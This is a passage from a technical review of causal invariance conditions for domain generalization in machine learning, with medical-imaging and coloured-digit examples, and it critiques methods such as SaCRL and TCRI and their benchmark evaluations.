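If nobody recorded the patients' ages, the difference between 72% and 48% could be because the first hospital has older patients or because its camera makes lesions look larger. The shares of large lesions are the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether a penalty on the difference would remove a distortion or useful content.

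Kavak and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails when a confounder is hidden. They argue that independence from the recorded sources of bias, within each class, is still the best available approximation, as long as the input contains no usable stand-in for the hidden confounder. This is reasonable if the goal is to block as many misleading paths as possible. But if the hospital is the recorded source of bias and age is the hidden confounder, the criterion also discourages using lesion size.

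An inaccurate stand-in for the confounder can still help. Suppose a note in the file classifies patients as old or young and is right nine times in ten. Among ill patients marked "old", large lesions appear in 79% of images at the first hospital and 68% at the second. Among those marked "young", the figures are 52% and 41%. Conditioning on the note reduces the gap between the hospitals from 24 points to 11. Kavak and colleagues point to proximal causal inference, a family of methods that can sometimes correct fully for a hidden confounder with suitable stand-ins.

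The sufficiency condition, Y ⊥ E | C, may also be an option. It holds whatever the patients' ages if annotators assign the label from the image alone, but it fails if the label records the true disease, as the figures of 22% and 34% showed.

The most direct remedy is to collect some pairs of images of the same patient. If some patients are scanned at both hospitals within a short time, each pair shows the same lesions at the same age, so any systematic difference between the two images comes from the hospitals. The matching penalty can use these pairs even if nobody knows what the confounder is.

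## Independence without invariance in a two-valued example

Suppose a developer has measured every confounder, and training has brought the penalty to exactly zero. The representation then satisfies its independence condition, but the hospital may still influence it. The smallest possible case shows this. The environment has two values, hospital 0 and hospital 1, and the representation is a single two-valued feature.

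### The order of strength

If W is a valid adjustment set, such as age in the lesion example, then

counterfactual invariance ⟹ φ(X) ⊥ E | W ⟹ interventional invariance.

The first implication is Fawkes and Evans's rule. It relies on *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, 2012), which shows that adjusting for W is valid exactly when, among patients with the same W, the hospital they attend is unrelated to what their representation would have been at any given hospital.

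The other implication follows from the adjustment formula, in which only the factor P(φ(X) = r | W = w, E = e) depends on the hospital. If φ(X) ⊥ E | W, this factor is the same for both hospitals, so φ(X) would have the same distribution whichever hospital everyone attended.

This argument fails if W is not a valid adjustment set. In the camera example, x₁ satisfied the label-conditional condition in the training data because a shift in the objects hid the effect of the camera's offset. Changing the offset would still change x₁.

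Fawkes and Evans also prove that independence given W is equivalent to a counterfactual statement about groups. In the example, if the patients of a given age who attended hospital 0 had attended hospital 1 instead, the distribution of φ(X) among them would have been the same. Quinzan and colleagues use this distributional sense when they call predictors that meet their independence criterion "provably counterfactually invariant". Individual patients' values could still change, even if the distribution within the group did not.

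### A feature that flips for every patient

Suppose hospital 0 takes all its retinal photographs in bright rooms and hospital 1 takes all of its in dim ones. At both hospitals, half of the photographs show a left eye, whether or not the patient is ill. Let φ(X) be 1 if the photograph is dark or shows a left eye, but not both (an "exclusive or", or XOR), and 0 otherwise.

At hospital 0, φ(X) is 1 for left eyes, and at hospital 1 it is 1 for right eyes. It is therefore 1 for half of the photographs at each hospital, among both ill and healthy patients, so the marginal and label-conditional penalties are both zero. Yet φ(X) would change for every patient if the other hospital photographed the same eye.

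The earlier representation that combined crowded nuclei with stain violated the label-conditional condition because crowding is related to disease. Conditioning on the label does not rule out the representation in this example, because which eye a photograph shows is unrelated to disease. However, learning this feature does not reduce the prediction loss, which may partly explain why the matching penalty made predictions more stable in the review experiments.

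### Interventional invariance without independence

The converse of the other implication also fails, as the representation that combined crowded nuclei with stain already showed. Replacing crowding with the label gives the extreme case. Suppose half of all tissue images show tumour, and a confounder makes dark stains more common among tumours. Let φ(X) be the XOR of the label and the nuisance factor, so it is 1 for tumours with a pale stain and for normal tissue with a dark stain.

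φ(X) would be 1 for half of the images if someone stained every slide pale, and also if they stained every slide dark, so the feature is interventionally invariant. But among tumour images, φ(X) is 1 for every pale image and 0 for every dark one, so it violates the label-conditional condition as strongly as possible, even though the label is a valid adjustment set. The example depends on balanced classes, because if only 30% of images showed tumour, φ(X) would be 1 for 30% of images under pale staining and 70% under dark staining.

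This contradicts a remark by Veitch and colleagues. In discussing the gap between their conditions and counterfactual invariance, they write that interventional invariance would also imply the conditions. That is true for only one of the cases in their theorem:

- **Helpful votes with confounding.** No adjustment is necessary, so observing the sentiment and setting it give the same distribution. Interventional invariance and the marginal condition are then the same thing.
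- **Anti-causal data.** The tumour example is a counterexample.
- **Helpful votes with selection.** Let φ(X) be the XOR of "contains a comparison" and "is positive". In the earlier example, half of all reviews contained a comparison, so setting the tone leaves φ(X) equal to 1 for half of them. Among the helpful reviews that remain visible, 75% contain a comparison whatever their tone, so φ(X) is 1 for 25% of the positive reviews and 75% of the negative ones.

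The theorem is unaffected because it assumes counterfactual invariance. For anti-causal data, the label-conditional condition is therefore stronger than interventional invariance and weaker than counterfactual invariance.

### How many cases would change

Fawkes and Evans calculate how much can be learned about individual cases when the condition holds. Assume that the hospital affects the feature φ(X) and that nothing confounds the two. Patients then fall into four groups, according to the value the feature would take at each hospital. Let p be the share of patients with φ(X) = 0, which is the same at both hospitals because the marginal condition holds. Let λ be the share whose feature would be 0 at either hospital. The other three shares follow from p and λ.

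| At hospital 0 | At hospital 1 | Share of patients | Least stable case, p = 0.5 | Least stable case, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | λ | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 2p + λ | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | p − λ | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | p − λ | 50% | 10% |

The data determine p but not λ, because nobody observes the same patient at both hospitals. The feature would stay the same for the patients in the top two rows, whose share is

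1 − 2p + 2λ.

No share can be negative, so λ lies between max(0, 2p − 1) and p. The share of patients whose feature would stay the same can then be anything from |1 − 2p| to 1. This range is 0 to 1 for p = 0.5 and 0.8 to 1 for p = 0.9. The feature that combines darkness with the left eye has p = 0.5 and λ = 0.

Fawkes and Evans conclude that no set of independences implies any bound on this share. They are right about independences alone, and their proof uses p = 0.5. A developer who also knows that the feature is skewed can bound the share, but the bound offers less protection than it seems to. In the last column of the table, 10% of patients have φ(X) = 1 at each hospital, but no patient has that value at both. If that value leads to a referral, every patient referred at one hospital would have been sent home from the other.

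For a feature with more than two values, a similar argument gives a bound above zero only if one value occurs in more than half of the cases. Most representations are lists of continuous numbers, so they have no such value.

A violated condition is more informative. If φ(X) is 0 for 90% of patients at hospital 0 and 60% at hospital 1, the same calculation shows that φ(X) would stay the same for between 50% and 70% of patients, so it would change for at least 30%. If the confounder is measured, one can repeat the calculation within each group of patients with the same confounder value.

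### Why exact invariance is rare

For p = 0.5, every λ from 0 to 0.5 fits the data, and only λ = 0.5 makes the feature invariant. This is one point on a line segment, and a point has length zero. Fawkes and Evans prove a general version for discrete variables: among the models that satisfy the independences, the counterfactually invariant ones have Lebesgue measure zero. (Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions.)

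The proof describes each model by the probabilities of all possible kinds of response. Invariance then becomes an equation between polynomials in the model's parameters. Such an equation holds either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. The two-valued example shows that it does not hold everywhere, so it holds only on a set of measure zero.

The result resembles the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates. The hierarchy's three layers are observations, interventions and counterfactuals. Models in which a lower layer fully determines a higher one have measure zero. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a finite case of this problem and measures how much is needed beyond the observed data to resolve it. In the two-valued example, nothing confounds the hospital,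 so the data determine the effects of interventions and only the counterfactual question remains open.

Invariance has measure zero, so it would be improbable if someone picked λ at random. It need not be improbable in practice, because developers design and train networks for a purpose. Independence also has measure zero among all models, since it requires two shares to be exactly equal, yet developers still train for it. A network that uses only the content part is exactly invariant. The theorem does rule out inferring invariance from independence alone.

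In almost all discrete models, a function is invariant exactly when it depends only on variables that the nuisance factor does not affect. This is because every kind of response has some positive probability in almost every model. If a function uses a variable that the nuisance factor affects, changing the nuisance factor will therefore change the function's value in some cases. Even one such case in a billion breaks exact invariance, so a function that is not invariant can still be stable in nearly all cases.

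If the nuisance factor affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. Fawkes and Evans point out that this matters for counterfactual fairness, where many researchers have argued that attributes such as sex affect almost everything else on record. It also seems to rule out useful invariant classifiers of photographs, since lighting affects every pixel.

Fawkes and Evans give an example in which X equals a random bit N when Z = 0, and N + 2 when Z = 1. The nuisance factor Z changes X in every case, yet whether X is odd depends only on N. Similarly, subtracting the reading of a blank patch removed the camera's offset, although the offset affected both readings. Photographs are not typical of all mathematically possible models. Lighting changes pixels in a regular way, which a network may be able to undo. Fawkes and Evans leave open how common such exceptions are outside discrete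 models.

### Invariance as the absence of a total effect

The XOR examples are not a problem for a developer who cares only about distributions. In *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) call a representation invariant if the environment has no total causal effect on it. This means that φ(X) would be independent of E if someone assigned the environments at random. Both XOR features meet this definition, with the stain treated as the environment in the tumour example.

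They assume that nothing causes the environment, that the environment does not affect the label, and that the two are independent. The marginal condition is then the same as invariance, as in the unconfounded tumour graph, so a penalty on differences between distributions penalises violations of invariance.

The appropriate definition depends on the purpose. Equal distributions are enough for a health service that wants every hospital to refer the same share of patients, but a patient who wants the same answer from every hospital needs counterfactual invariance. The absence of a total effect also does not ensure accurate predictions, because the XOR of tumour and dark stain equals 1 for a tumour on a pale slide and for normal tissue on a dark one.

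Chevalley and colleagues also change how the penalty is computed during training. Each step draws a batch from every environment, cuts each batch at a random point, and pools the first parts and the remaining parts separately. It then computes one distance between the two pools, instead of one for each pair of environments. On DomainNet, which has six environments, this raised the accuracy of training with the MMD penalty from 23.4% to 38.9%, though plain training reached 40.6%. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, the old and new forms of two matching penalties gave accuracies between 59.5% and 64.6%, below the 70.3% of plain training. The standard deviations were 6 to 11 percentage points.

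Chevalley and colleagues ran a simulation that follows their assumptions. The strongest penalty made the environment impossible to recover from the representation, but accuracy on the label fell to 54.2%. They attribute this to a strong correlation between label and environment, although the simulation draws the two independently. One of the three input features depends only on the label and noise, and it alone would allow an accuracy of 69%, so the penalty removed more than invariance required.

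### When the environment causes the label

One of these assumptions fails if the hospital makes patients ill. Suppose a model detects infected surgical wounds from photographs. Because of differences in hygiene, 10% of wounds become infected at hospital 0 and 30% at hospital 1. Redness appears in 90% of infected wounds and 10% of others. Conditioning on the label blocks the chain E → Y → C in the graph, so redness satisfies the label-conditional condition. But the hospital has a total effect on redness, which would appear in 18% of wounds if all patients went to hospital 0 and in 34% if they all went to hospital 1. Redness is therefore not even interventionally invariant. This does not contradict the order of strength, because the label lies on the causal path from hospital to redness and so is not a valid adjustment set.

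Invariance is the wrong goal here because a representation that the hospital could not influence would have to ignore the infection. The developer wants the hospital to affect the representation only through the label, and the label-conditional condition expresses this for distributions. Kavak and colleagues prove that, in their assumed graph, the condition makes the indirect and spurious counterfactual effects between label and prediction zero. These effects compare probabilities, so they can be zero even if individual predictions would change.

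Slavutsky and Blei study the case where hospitals use different diagnostic criteria. The graph is then C → Y ← E, and the situation is reversed. Suppose half of the patients at each hospital have a shadow on the lung. A strict hospital diagnoses pneumonia in half of the patients with a shadow and in none of the others. A lenient one diagnoses it in everyone with a shadow and in 20% of the others. The hospital has no effect on shadows, so a representation that records them is invariant. But it violates the label-conditional condition, because 100% of diagnosed patients have a shadow at the strict hospital and 83% do at the lenient one.

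The sufficiency condition also fails, because a shadow leads to a diagnosis 50% of the time at one hospital and 100% of the time at the other. Slavutsky and Blei note that in general no representation can satisfy this condition in this graph. Their method averages over the possible shifts of a new hospital and is simple to apply when the label has two values. With the usual symmetric models, averaging changes the probabilities but not which label is more likely, so a developer who needs only a yes-or-no answer can skip the averaging.

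### Environments not seen in training

Even counterfactual invariance between the training hospitals does not guarantee invariance at a third. Let φ(X) be 1 if the nuclei are crowded or the stain is darker than any used at hospitals 0 and 1. For those two hospitals, φ(X) records only crowding, and restaining a slide the way either hospital does would never change it. At a third hospital with a darker stain, φ(X) is 1 for every image. Veitch and colleagues mention unobserved values of the nuisance factor as one reason independence does not rule out a causal effect.

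For the sufficiency condition, the comparison covers only inputs that occur in every training environment. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, also works out what the environments must be like for a search over sets of measured variables to succeed:

- To rule out sets that contain an effect of the label, some environments must differ in how the label relates to those variables.
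- To rule out sets that lack a direct cause of the label, some environments must shift the missing cause in a way that changes the label's relation to the remaining variables.

If both requirements hold, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no effect of the label. These sets can also contain other variables, and only the smallest set consists of just the direct causes. If two hospitals use the same scanner in the same way, comparing the hospitals cannot reveal that a model relies on the scanner.

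Even when environments differ, the distribution of a feature given the label can match across them by accident. Suppose two style features average 1 and 3 for tumours at hospital 0, and 3 and 1 at hospital 1. For normal tissue, the averages have the opposite signs. Each feature is normally distributed around its average with variance 1, independently of the other. Their sum averages 4 for tumours and −4 for normal tissue at both hospitals, so it satisfies the label-conditional condition exactly, and it identifies tumours with over 99% accuracy. At a hospital where the signs of the averages are reversed, it is wrong over 99% of the time.

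A third training hospital would rule out this sum unless its averages also added up to 4. With many style features, however, there are many more combinations to rule out. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) prove in *Iterative Feature Matching* that when the test environments reverse the link between style and label, plain training and invariant risk minimisation can both fail if there are no more training environments than style dimensions.

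The number of environments their own method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of style dimensions. In each of several rounds, the method uses a new group of environments to match the features within each class and discards the dimensions that do not match. A combination that matches by accident in one group is unlikely to do so in the next. The guarantee assumes unlimited data from each environment, inputs that are linear mixtures of normally distributed features, and some random variation in how the style features vary together in each environment.

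In *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, Cheng and Li (2026) give an example with trained networks. They trained the networks on four versions of handwritten digits (clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast) and tested them on four others (rotated, inverted, thick and thin). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training versions | Inverted digits | Average of the four unseen versions |
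|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 97.6 to 98.4 | 9.8 | 57.9 |
| MMD penalty | 96.8 to 100.0 | 34.2 | 69.2 |
| Class-conditional adversarial training | 96.2 to 99.8 | 26.8 | 70.3 |
| Cheng and Li's method | 94.0 to 96.9 | 85.4 | 87.4 |

Matching did better than plain training, but it left most inverted digits misclassified, because no training version had swapped black and white.

Cheng and Li distinguish observational invariance from interventional invariance, where an intervention changes one part of the representation rather than the environment. Their method divides the representation into segments and runs two checks on each. It swaps in the corresponding segment from another image to see whether a correct prediction becomes wrong, and it keeps the segment but replaces all the others to see whether the prediction stays correct. It then trains a new classifier on the few segments that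 do best in every training version. These checks measure a segment's effect on the classifier's prediction, not its causal relation to the label, so a misleading segment that works equally well in all the training versions would pass them.

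## Choosing the condition when the causal graph is unknown

Every choice of penalty so far has started from a causal graph, but a developer may not have one. Suppose a model predicts lung disease from hospital records of coughing, smoking and a blood marker.

- Coughing is a symptom. If ill patients cough equally often at every hospital, and so do healthy ones, it satisfies the label-conditional condition.
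- Smoking is a cause. It may be more common at one hospital, but if smokers run the same risk everywhere, and so do non-smokers, it satisfies the sufficiency condition.
- The marker does not cause the disease, but the two share a genetic cause. If the gene is equally common at every hospital, the marker satisfies the marginal condition. If it is not, the marker generally violates all three.

A developer who does not know what the marker measures cannot tell which penalty to use. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose using the data to choose it. Their method, SaCRL, considers the three families of graphs that Wang and Veitch identified: anti-causal, confounded-outcome and confounded-descendant. Assigning a problem to one of these families by hand is easy to get wrong, as their own clinical example shows. It places biomarkers that share a genetic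 cause with the diagnosis in the confounded-descendant family, but if the gene's frequency differs between hospitals, such markers violate that family's sufficiency condition, because the gene still links hospital and diagnosis once the marker is known.

### A score for each condition

SaCRL measures violations with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the unconditional form of the HSCIC except that the MMD is squared. In the earlier example, crowded nuclei appear in 42% of one hospital's images and 18% of the other's. With equally many images from each hospital, and a kernel that is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, the HSIC between crowding and hospital is (0.42 − 0.18)² / 4 = 0.0144.

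The three scores are

marginal: HSIC(φ(X), E)

label-conditional: HSIC(φ(X) − its average given Y, E − its average given Y)

sufficiency: HSIC(Y − its average given φ(X), E − its average given φ(X))

with regressions supplying the averages. A soft minimum combines the scores V₁, V₂ and V₃ into one penalty:

soft minimum = −(1/β) × ln( exp(−βV₁) + exp(−βV₂) + exp(−βV₃) )

Each score V influences training in proportion to exp(−βV). For scores of 0, 0.05 and 0.10, β = 1 gives weights of 35%, 33% and 32%, while β = 50 gives 92%, 8% and 1%. A large β therefore concentrates the penalty on the condition the representation already comes closest to satisfying.

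Training minimises

prediction loss + λ × soft minimum

where the prediction loss is the average over the worse half of the environments. This loss rules out a constant representation, which has marginal and label-conditional scores of zero but cannot predict the label. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Train the encoder and predictor without a penalty, so that the search starts from a representation that predicts the label.
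2. Draw a batch from every environment and compute the representations.
3. Pool the batches and compute the three scores.
4. Convert the scores into weights. β rises gradually during the first half of training and then stays constant.
5. Adjust the network to lower the total loss, and return to step 2 until training ends.
6. Compute the scores once more and report the graph whose condition has the lowest score.

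The gradual rise in β matters because early scores are noisy. When Behnam and Wang made the program pick the lowest score at every step in tests on simulated data, the share of runs that found the right graph fell from 89.0% to 79.5%.

For mixed records like those in the lung example, they also describe a version that chooses a condition for each feature separately, or none if every score is too high. This version can fail even for a true cause. For example, smoking alone violates the sufficiency condition if exposure to asbestos, another cause, differs between hospitals. In all the experiments, they choose one condition for the whole representation.

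### Can a predictive representation satisfy only one condition?

The method relies on the assumption that a representation which predicts the label well can satisfy only the condition that belongs to the true graph. Behnam and Wang define a "faithfulness gap", η, as the lowest score that any sufficiently predictive representation can reach on a wrong condition, and they take η to be positive. For n examples per environment and a kernel whose values never exceed 1, they then prove that

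P(correct graph) ≥ 1 − 6 exp(−nη² / 2048).

This guarantee is very loose. Two fair coins that always agree have an HSIC of 0.25, so a gap of 0.1 would be large, but the formula requires about 980,000 examples per environment for a 95% chance of success.

The larger problem is that the proof uses d-separation to show only that the content part violates the two wrong conditions in each graph. It does not show that every other predictive representation violates them too.

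The coloured digits are a counterexample. Colour satisfies the marginal condition, and shape satisfies all three. But in the harder training environment, colour predicts 80% of labels correctly, which is the most any predictor can achieve, while shape predicts 75%. For large β, the penalty is close to the lowest of the three scores. That score is zero for both features, so the training objective favours colour.

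Another weakness of the sufficiency score is that, when the label has only two values, it can be positive even though the condition holds. Suppose the risk of a stroke is 30% for patients with high blood pressure and 10% for the others, at every hospital. Subtracting each group's average from the label leaves 0.7 or −0.3 for the first group and 0.9 or −0.1 for the second, so the remainder determines which group a patient is in. If high blood pressure is more common at one hospital, the remainder for the hospital determines the group too. The two remainders are then dependent, which makes the score positive. Behnam and Wang's consistency result excludes this case by assuming that the remainders are independent of the conditioning variable, which is impossible here.

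### Recovering known graphs

Behnam and Wang first tested SaCRL on simulated data with ten features and three environments. On anti-causal data, it identified the graph in 68% of runs with 500 samples and 95% with 5,000. On confounded-descendant data with 2,000 samples, it did so in 71.5% of runs with two environments, 89.0% with three and 96.5% with four.

The published equations make these figures hard to interpret. In the anti-causal simulation, the label is a fair coin toss in every environment. Any representation that satisfies the label-conditional condition therefore satisfies the other two, so the gap the theory requires is zero. In the confounded-outcome simulation, the noise in the content features has a different variance in each environment, so these features violate the marginal condition. The label depends only on these features, so they satisfy the sufficiency condition instead.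 The method can therefore return the intended graph even when the content features violate that graph's condition.

A second test is more convincing because its graphs come from the published networks ASIA (lung disease), ALARM (patient monitoring) and SACHS (signalling proteins). Behnam and Wang chose a variable as the label and used its Markov blanket (its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects) as the input. Given the blanket, the other variables in the network add no information about the label. They created environments by altering a hidden cause outside the blanket, and checked by simulation that the right condition held and a competing one failed.

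SaCRL chose the right graph in 75% to 95% of runs on the five resulting benchmarks. Always giving the same answer would be right on at most three of them. However, the selection favoured clear cases, because Behnam and Wang meant to keep only benchmarks where the competing violation exceeded five standard deviations of its chance level. The hardest benchmark has a reported value of 4.2, which should have excluded it. None of the five graphs is anti-causal, so the test does not cover that family, which includes most of the medical images in earlier examples.

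The difference between the two largest weights gives some indication of how reliable the chosen graph is. In simulated runs, the chosen graph was right 42% of the time when the difference was below 0.1, compared with 95% when it was above 0.5.

### Coloured digits and image benchmarks

Behnam and Wang trained on 5,000 coloured-digit images from each of the two usual environments and tested on images where the link between colour and label reverses.

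| Method | Condition | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | none | 27.2% |
| IRM | sufficiency | 21.3% |
| CIRCE | label-conditional | 10.3% |
| SaCRL | chosen from the data | 45.2% |

SaCRL did best, but random guessing between the two classes would give 50% accuracy, and a model that ignored colour could reach about 75%. SaCRL selected the anti-causal graph in 92% of runs. Behnam and Wang consider this graph correct, but the data cannot establish that because shape satisfies all three conditions.

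CIRCE imposes the condition that the SaCRL paper treats as correct, but its accuracy is only what a model using colour alone would get, so imposing the right condition was not enough. SaCRL also differs from CIRCE in its prediction loss and in how it measures dependence. Testing a version of SaCRL restricted to the label-conditional score would have shown whether choosing the condition from the data helped.

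Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty weight λ using accuracy in the test environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that evaluations should minimise such leaks of test information, since the task is by definition to predict in an environment absent from the training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) goes further and regards a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

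On PACS, SaCRL trained on three of the four image styles at a time and gave the conditions these weights:

| Style left out | Label-conditional | Sufficiency | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Paintings | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Cartoons | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Sketches | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The preferred condition depends on which style is left out of training, even though any two training sets share two styles. The causal relation between a painting and its label cannot depend on whether the other training images include photographs or sketches. The weights therefore reflect how well each condition fits, not which graph is true.

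In all four cases, even the lowest score was significantly above its chance level. Behnam and Wang conclude that no condition holds exactly and that SaCRL has found only the closest one. The scores are evidence, but not proof, that a standard benchmark fits none of the three conditions. Training balances the penalty against the prediction loss, so it may not reach a representation that satisfies a condition, and the sufficiency score can be positive even when its condition holds.

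The check can also miss that all three graphs are wrong, as it did in a simulation where input and label influence each other equally. The lowest score there did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.18). SaCRL still predicted better than plain training, with an accuracy of 73.9% against 61.2%.

SaCRL averaged 64.3% accuracy on unseen styles in PACS, compared with 62.2% for plain training. On two other image collections, VLCS and OfficeHome, it gained 4.4 and 3.1 percentage points over plain training. These experiments trained only a few layers on top of a fixed pretrained network. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network, with photographs held out, SaCRL reached 95.0% and plain training 95.1%. They did not report this test for the other styles, where the gains with a fixed network had been larger.

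These benchmarks may also contain little for a method to correct. According to *Spawrious* (2023), most data sets in DomainBed, the suite that includes PACS, contain no deliberate spurious link between environment and label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed, found that plain training, done carefully, matched the best methods on all its data sets. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reported similar results on clinical data. Specialised methods had a significant advantage only when the spurious link was extremely strong, and even then they did much worse than plain training did on data without the link.

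### Imposing several independences at once

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, avoid choosing among the three conditions. They sort graphs by whether plain training already suffices:

- **Easy graphs.** The content causes both the label and the style, C → Y and C → S. For example, severe illness leads to both readmission and a long hospital stay. Once the severity is known, the length of stay adds nothing, so plain training with enough data has no reason to use it.
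- **Hard graphs.** The label affects the style, Y → S. The style then adds information about the label, and plain training uses it.

In the hard graphs, content and style are independent within each class and environment:

C ⊥ S | Y, E

Conditioning on the label Y blocks the path between the content C and S that runs through Y, whether C causes Y or Y causes C. A developer can therefore use this conditional independence without knowing the causal direction.

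Because nobody observes C and S separately, Salaudeen and Koyejo train a content encoder for C and a second encoder for S. A single predictor, shared by all environments, predicts the label from the content encoder's output. A separate predictor for each environment uses both outputs, which encourages the two encoders together to keep all the useful information. An HSIC penalty makes the two outputs independent within each class and environment. After training, the developer keeps only the content encoder and the shared predictor.

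An earlier version, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), also imposes the sufficiency condition on the content encoder. For data where the content causes the label, the two requirements work together:

1. Smoking and asbestos both cause lung disease, so they are dependent among ill patients. Dividing them between the encoders would violate the first independence, so they must stay together.
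2. Style features are colliders between environment and label, so the sufficiency condition keeps them out of the content encoder.

The first step does not work for anti-causal data. Two symptoms can be independent given the disease, so one of them can end up in the style encoder.

The 2024 version drops the sufficiency penalty and states that the remaining independence condition identifies the content. This cannot be right in general, because C ⊥ S | Y, E stays the same if C and S are swapped. With the coloured digits, the content encoder could record colour and the style encoder shape. The independence penalty would still be zero, and the shared predictor would do better on the training data.

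In practice the method did not simply learn colour. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 45.1%, compared with 10.0% for plain training and 9.9% for IRM. When Salaudeen and Koyejo chose the settings on the test environment, accuracy rose to 65.7%. SaCRL's 45.2% also benefited from choosing settings on the test environment, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

They also rearranged PACS so that a picture's style was a misleading clue to whether its subject was urban. In the worst environment, their method reached 62.3% and the next best method reached 37.7%. They classify the causal graph for wildlife camera photographs as easy, so plain training should have been enough there. But it averaged 44.2%, against 49.2% for their method, so either the classification is wrong or there was too little data for the theory to apply.

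### What knowledge of the graph adds

The opposing view is that the graph must come from knowledge of how the data arose. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) explains that even unlimited training data cannot reveal causal relations without further assumptions, because these relations are not properties of the joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kiciman and Sharma, 2022) derives the penalty from a graph the developer supplies. Its experiments also require a record of the nuisance factor, a requirement Salaudeen and Koyejo wanted to avoid.

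Data from several environments do reveal more than data from one. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, work out what a developer must assume to do without the graph:

- All environments share one graph, and any mechanism that is the same in every training environment stays the same in the new one.
- If the relation between representation and label is equal across the training environments, this follows from the graph and is not a coincidence.

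Under these assumptions, the training data determine the probability of a two-valued label given φ(X) in the new environment exactly when this probability is the same in all the training environments. This is the sufficiency condition, and it applies whatever the direction of the causal arrows. The condition is necessary because the assumptions allow the new environment to be identical to any one of the training environments. A label-conditional representation can still have stable error rates, but turning its output into a probability requires the disease rate in the new environment.

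An expert's graph can support predictions that no comparison of environments would justify. Suppose an expert knows that a new hospital shares its smokers' risk of disease with hospital 1, and shares with hospital 2 how often ill and healthy smokers cough. At hospital 1, 30% of smokers are ill. At hospital 2, 80% of ill smokers and 20% of healthy ones cough. The probability that a coughing smoker at the new hospital is ill is then

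(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%.

This probability may differ from those at both training hospitals, and the sufficiency condition would then rule out using the cough. In a simulation by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, a predictor that combined mechanisms in this way had a clearly lower loss than the best invariant predictor, while plain training was only slightly better than guessing.

### When no data can decide

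If two graphs can both produce the same joint distribution of X, Y and E, we cannot use data on these variables alone to choose between them. Collecting data from more patients at the same hospitals only gives a more precise estimate of that distribution.

Behnam and Wang suggest checking before training whether the environments differ enough to test each condition. If the distribution of inputs within each class is the same everywhere, for example, the label-conditional condition is untestable, and they remove the anti-causal graph from the candidates. But anti-causal data from hospitals that differ only in their disease rates also fits this pattern. The check then discards the true graph and keeps the two wrong ones, whose penalties discourage the model from using the content.

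Even environments that differ in the right way can fail to determine the causal graph. In a medical version of the coloured digits example, a drug replaces colour and recovery replaces the label. Two hospitals each give the drug to half of their patients. At one, 90% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients recover; at the other, 80% and 20% do. A blood test taken afterwards replaces shape, and it agrees with the outcome for 75% of patients. All the probabilities are the same as in the two training environments for the digits.

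The drug causes recovery, but in the digit data the label causes the colour. A marginal penalty would rightly allow a model to use the drug, but for the same numerical reason it would also allow a model to use colour. A label-conditional penalty would discourage both. We can tell the two cases apart because we know from outside the data that doctors gave the drug before the patients recovered, and that the experimenters coloured the digits after assigning the labels.
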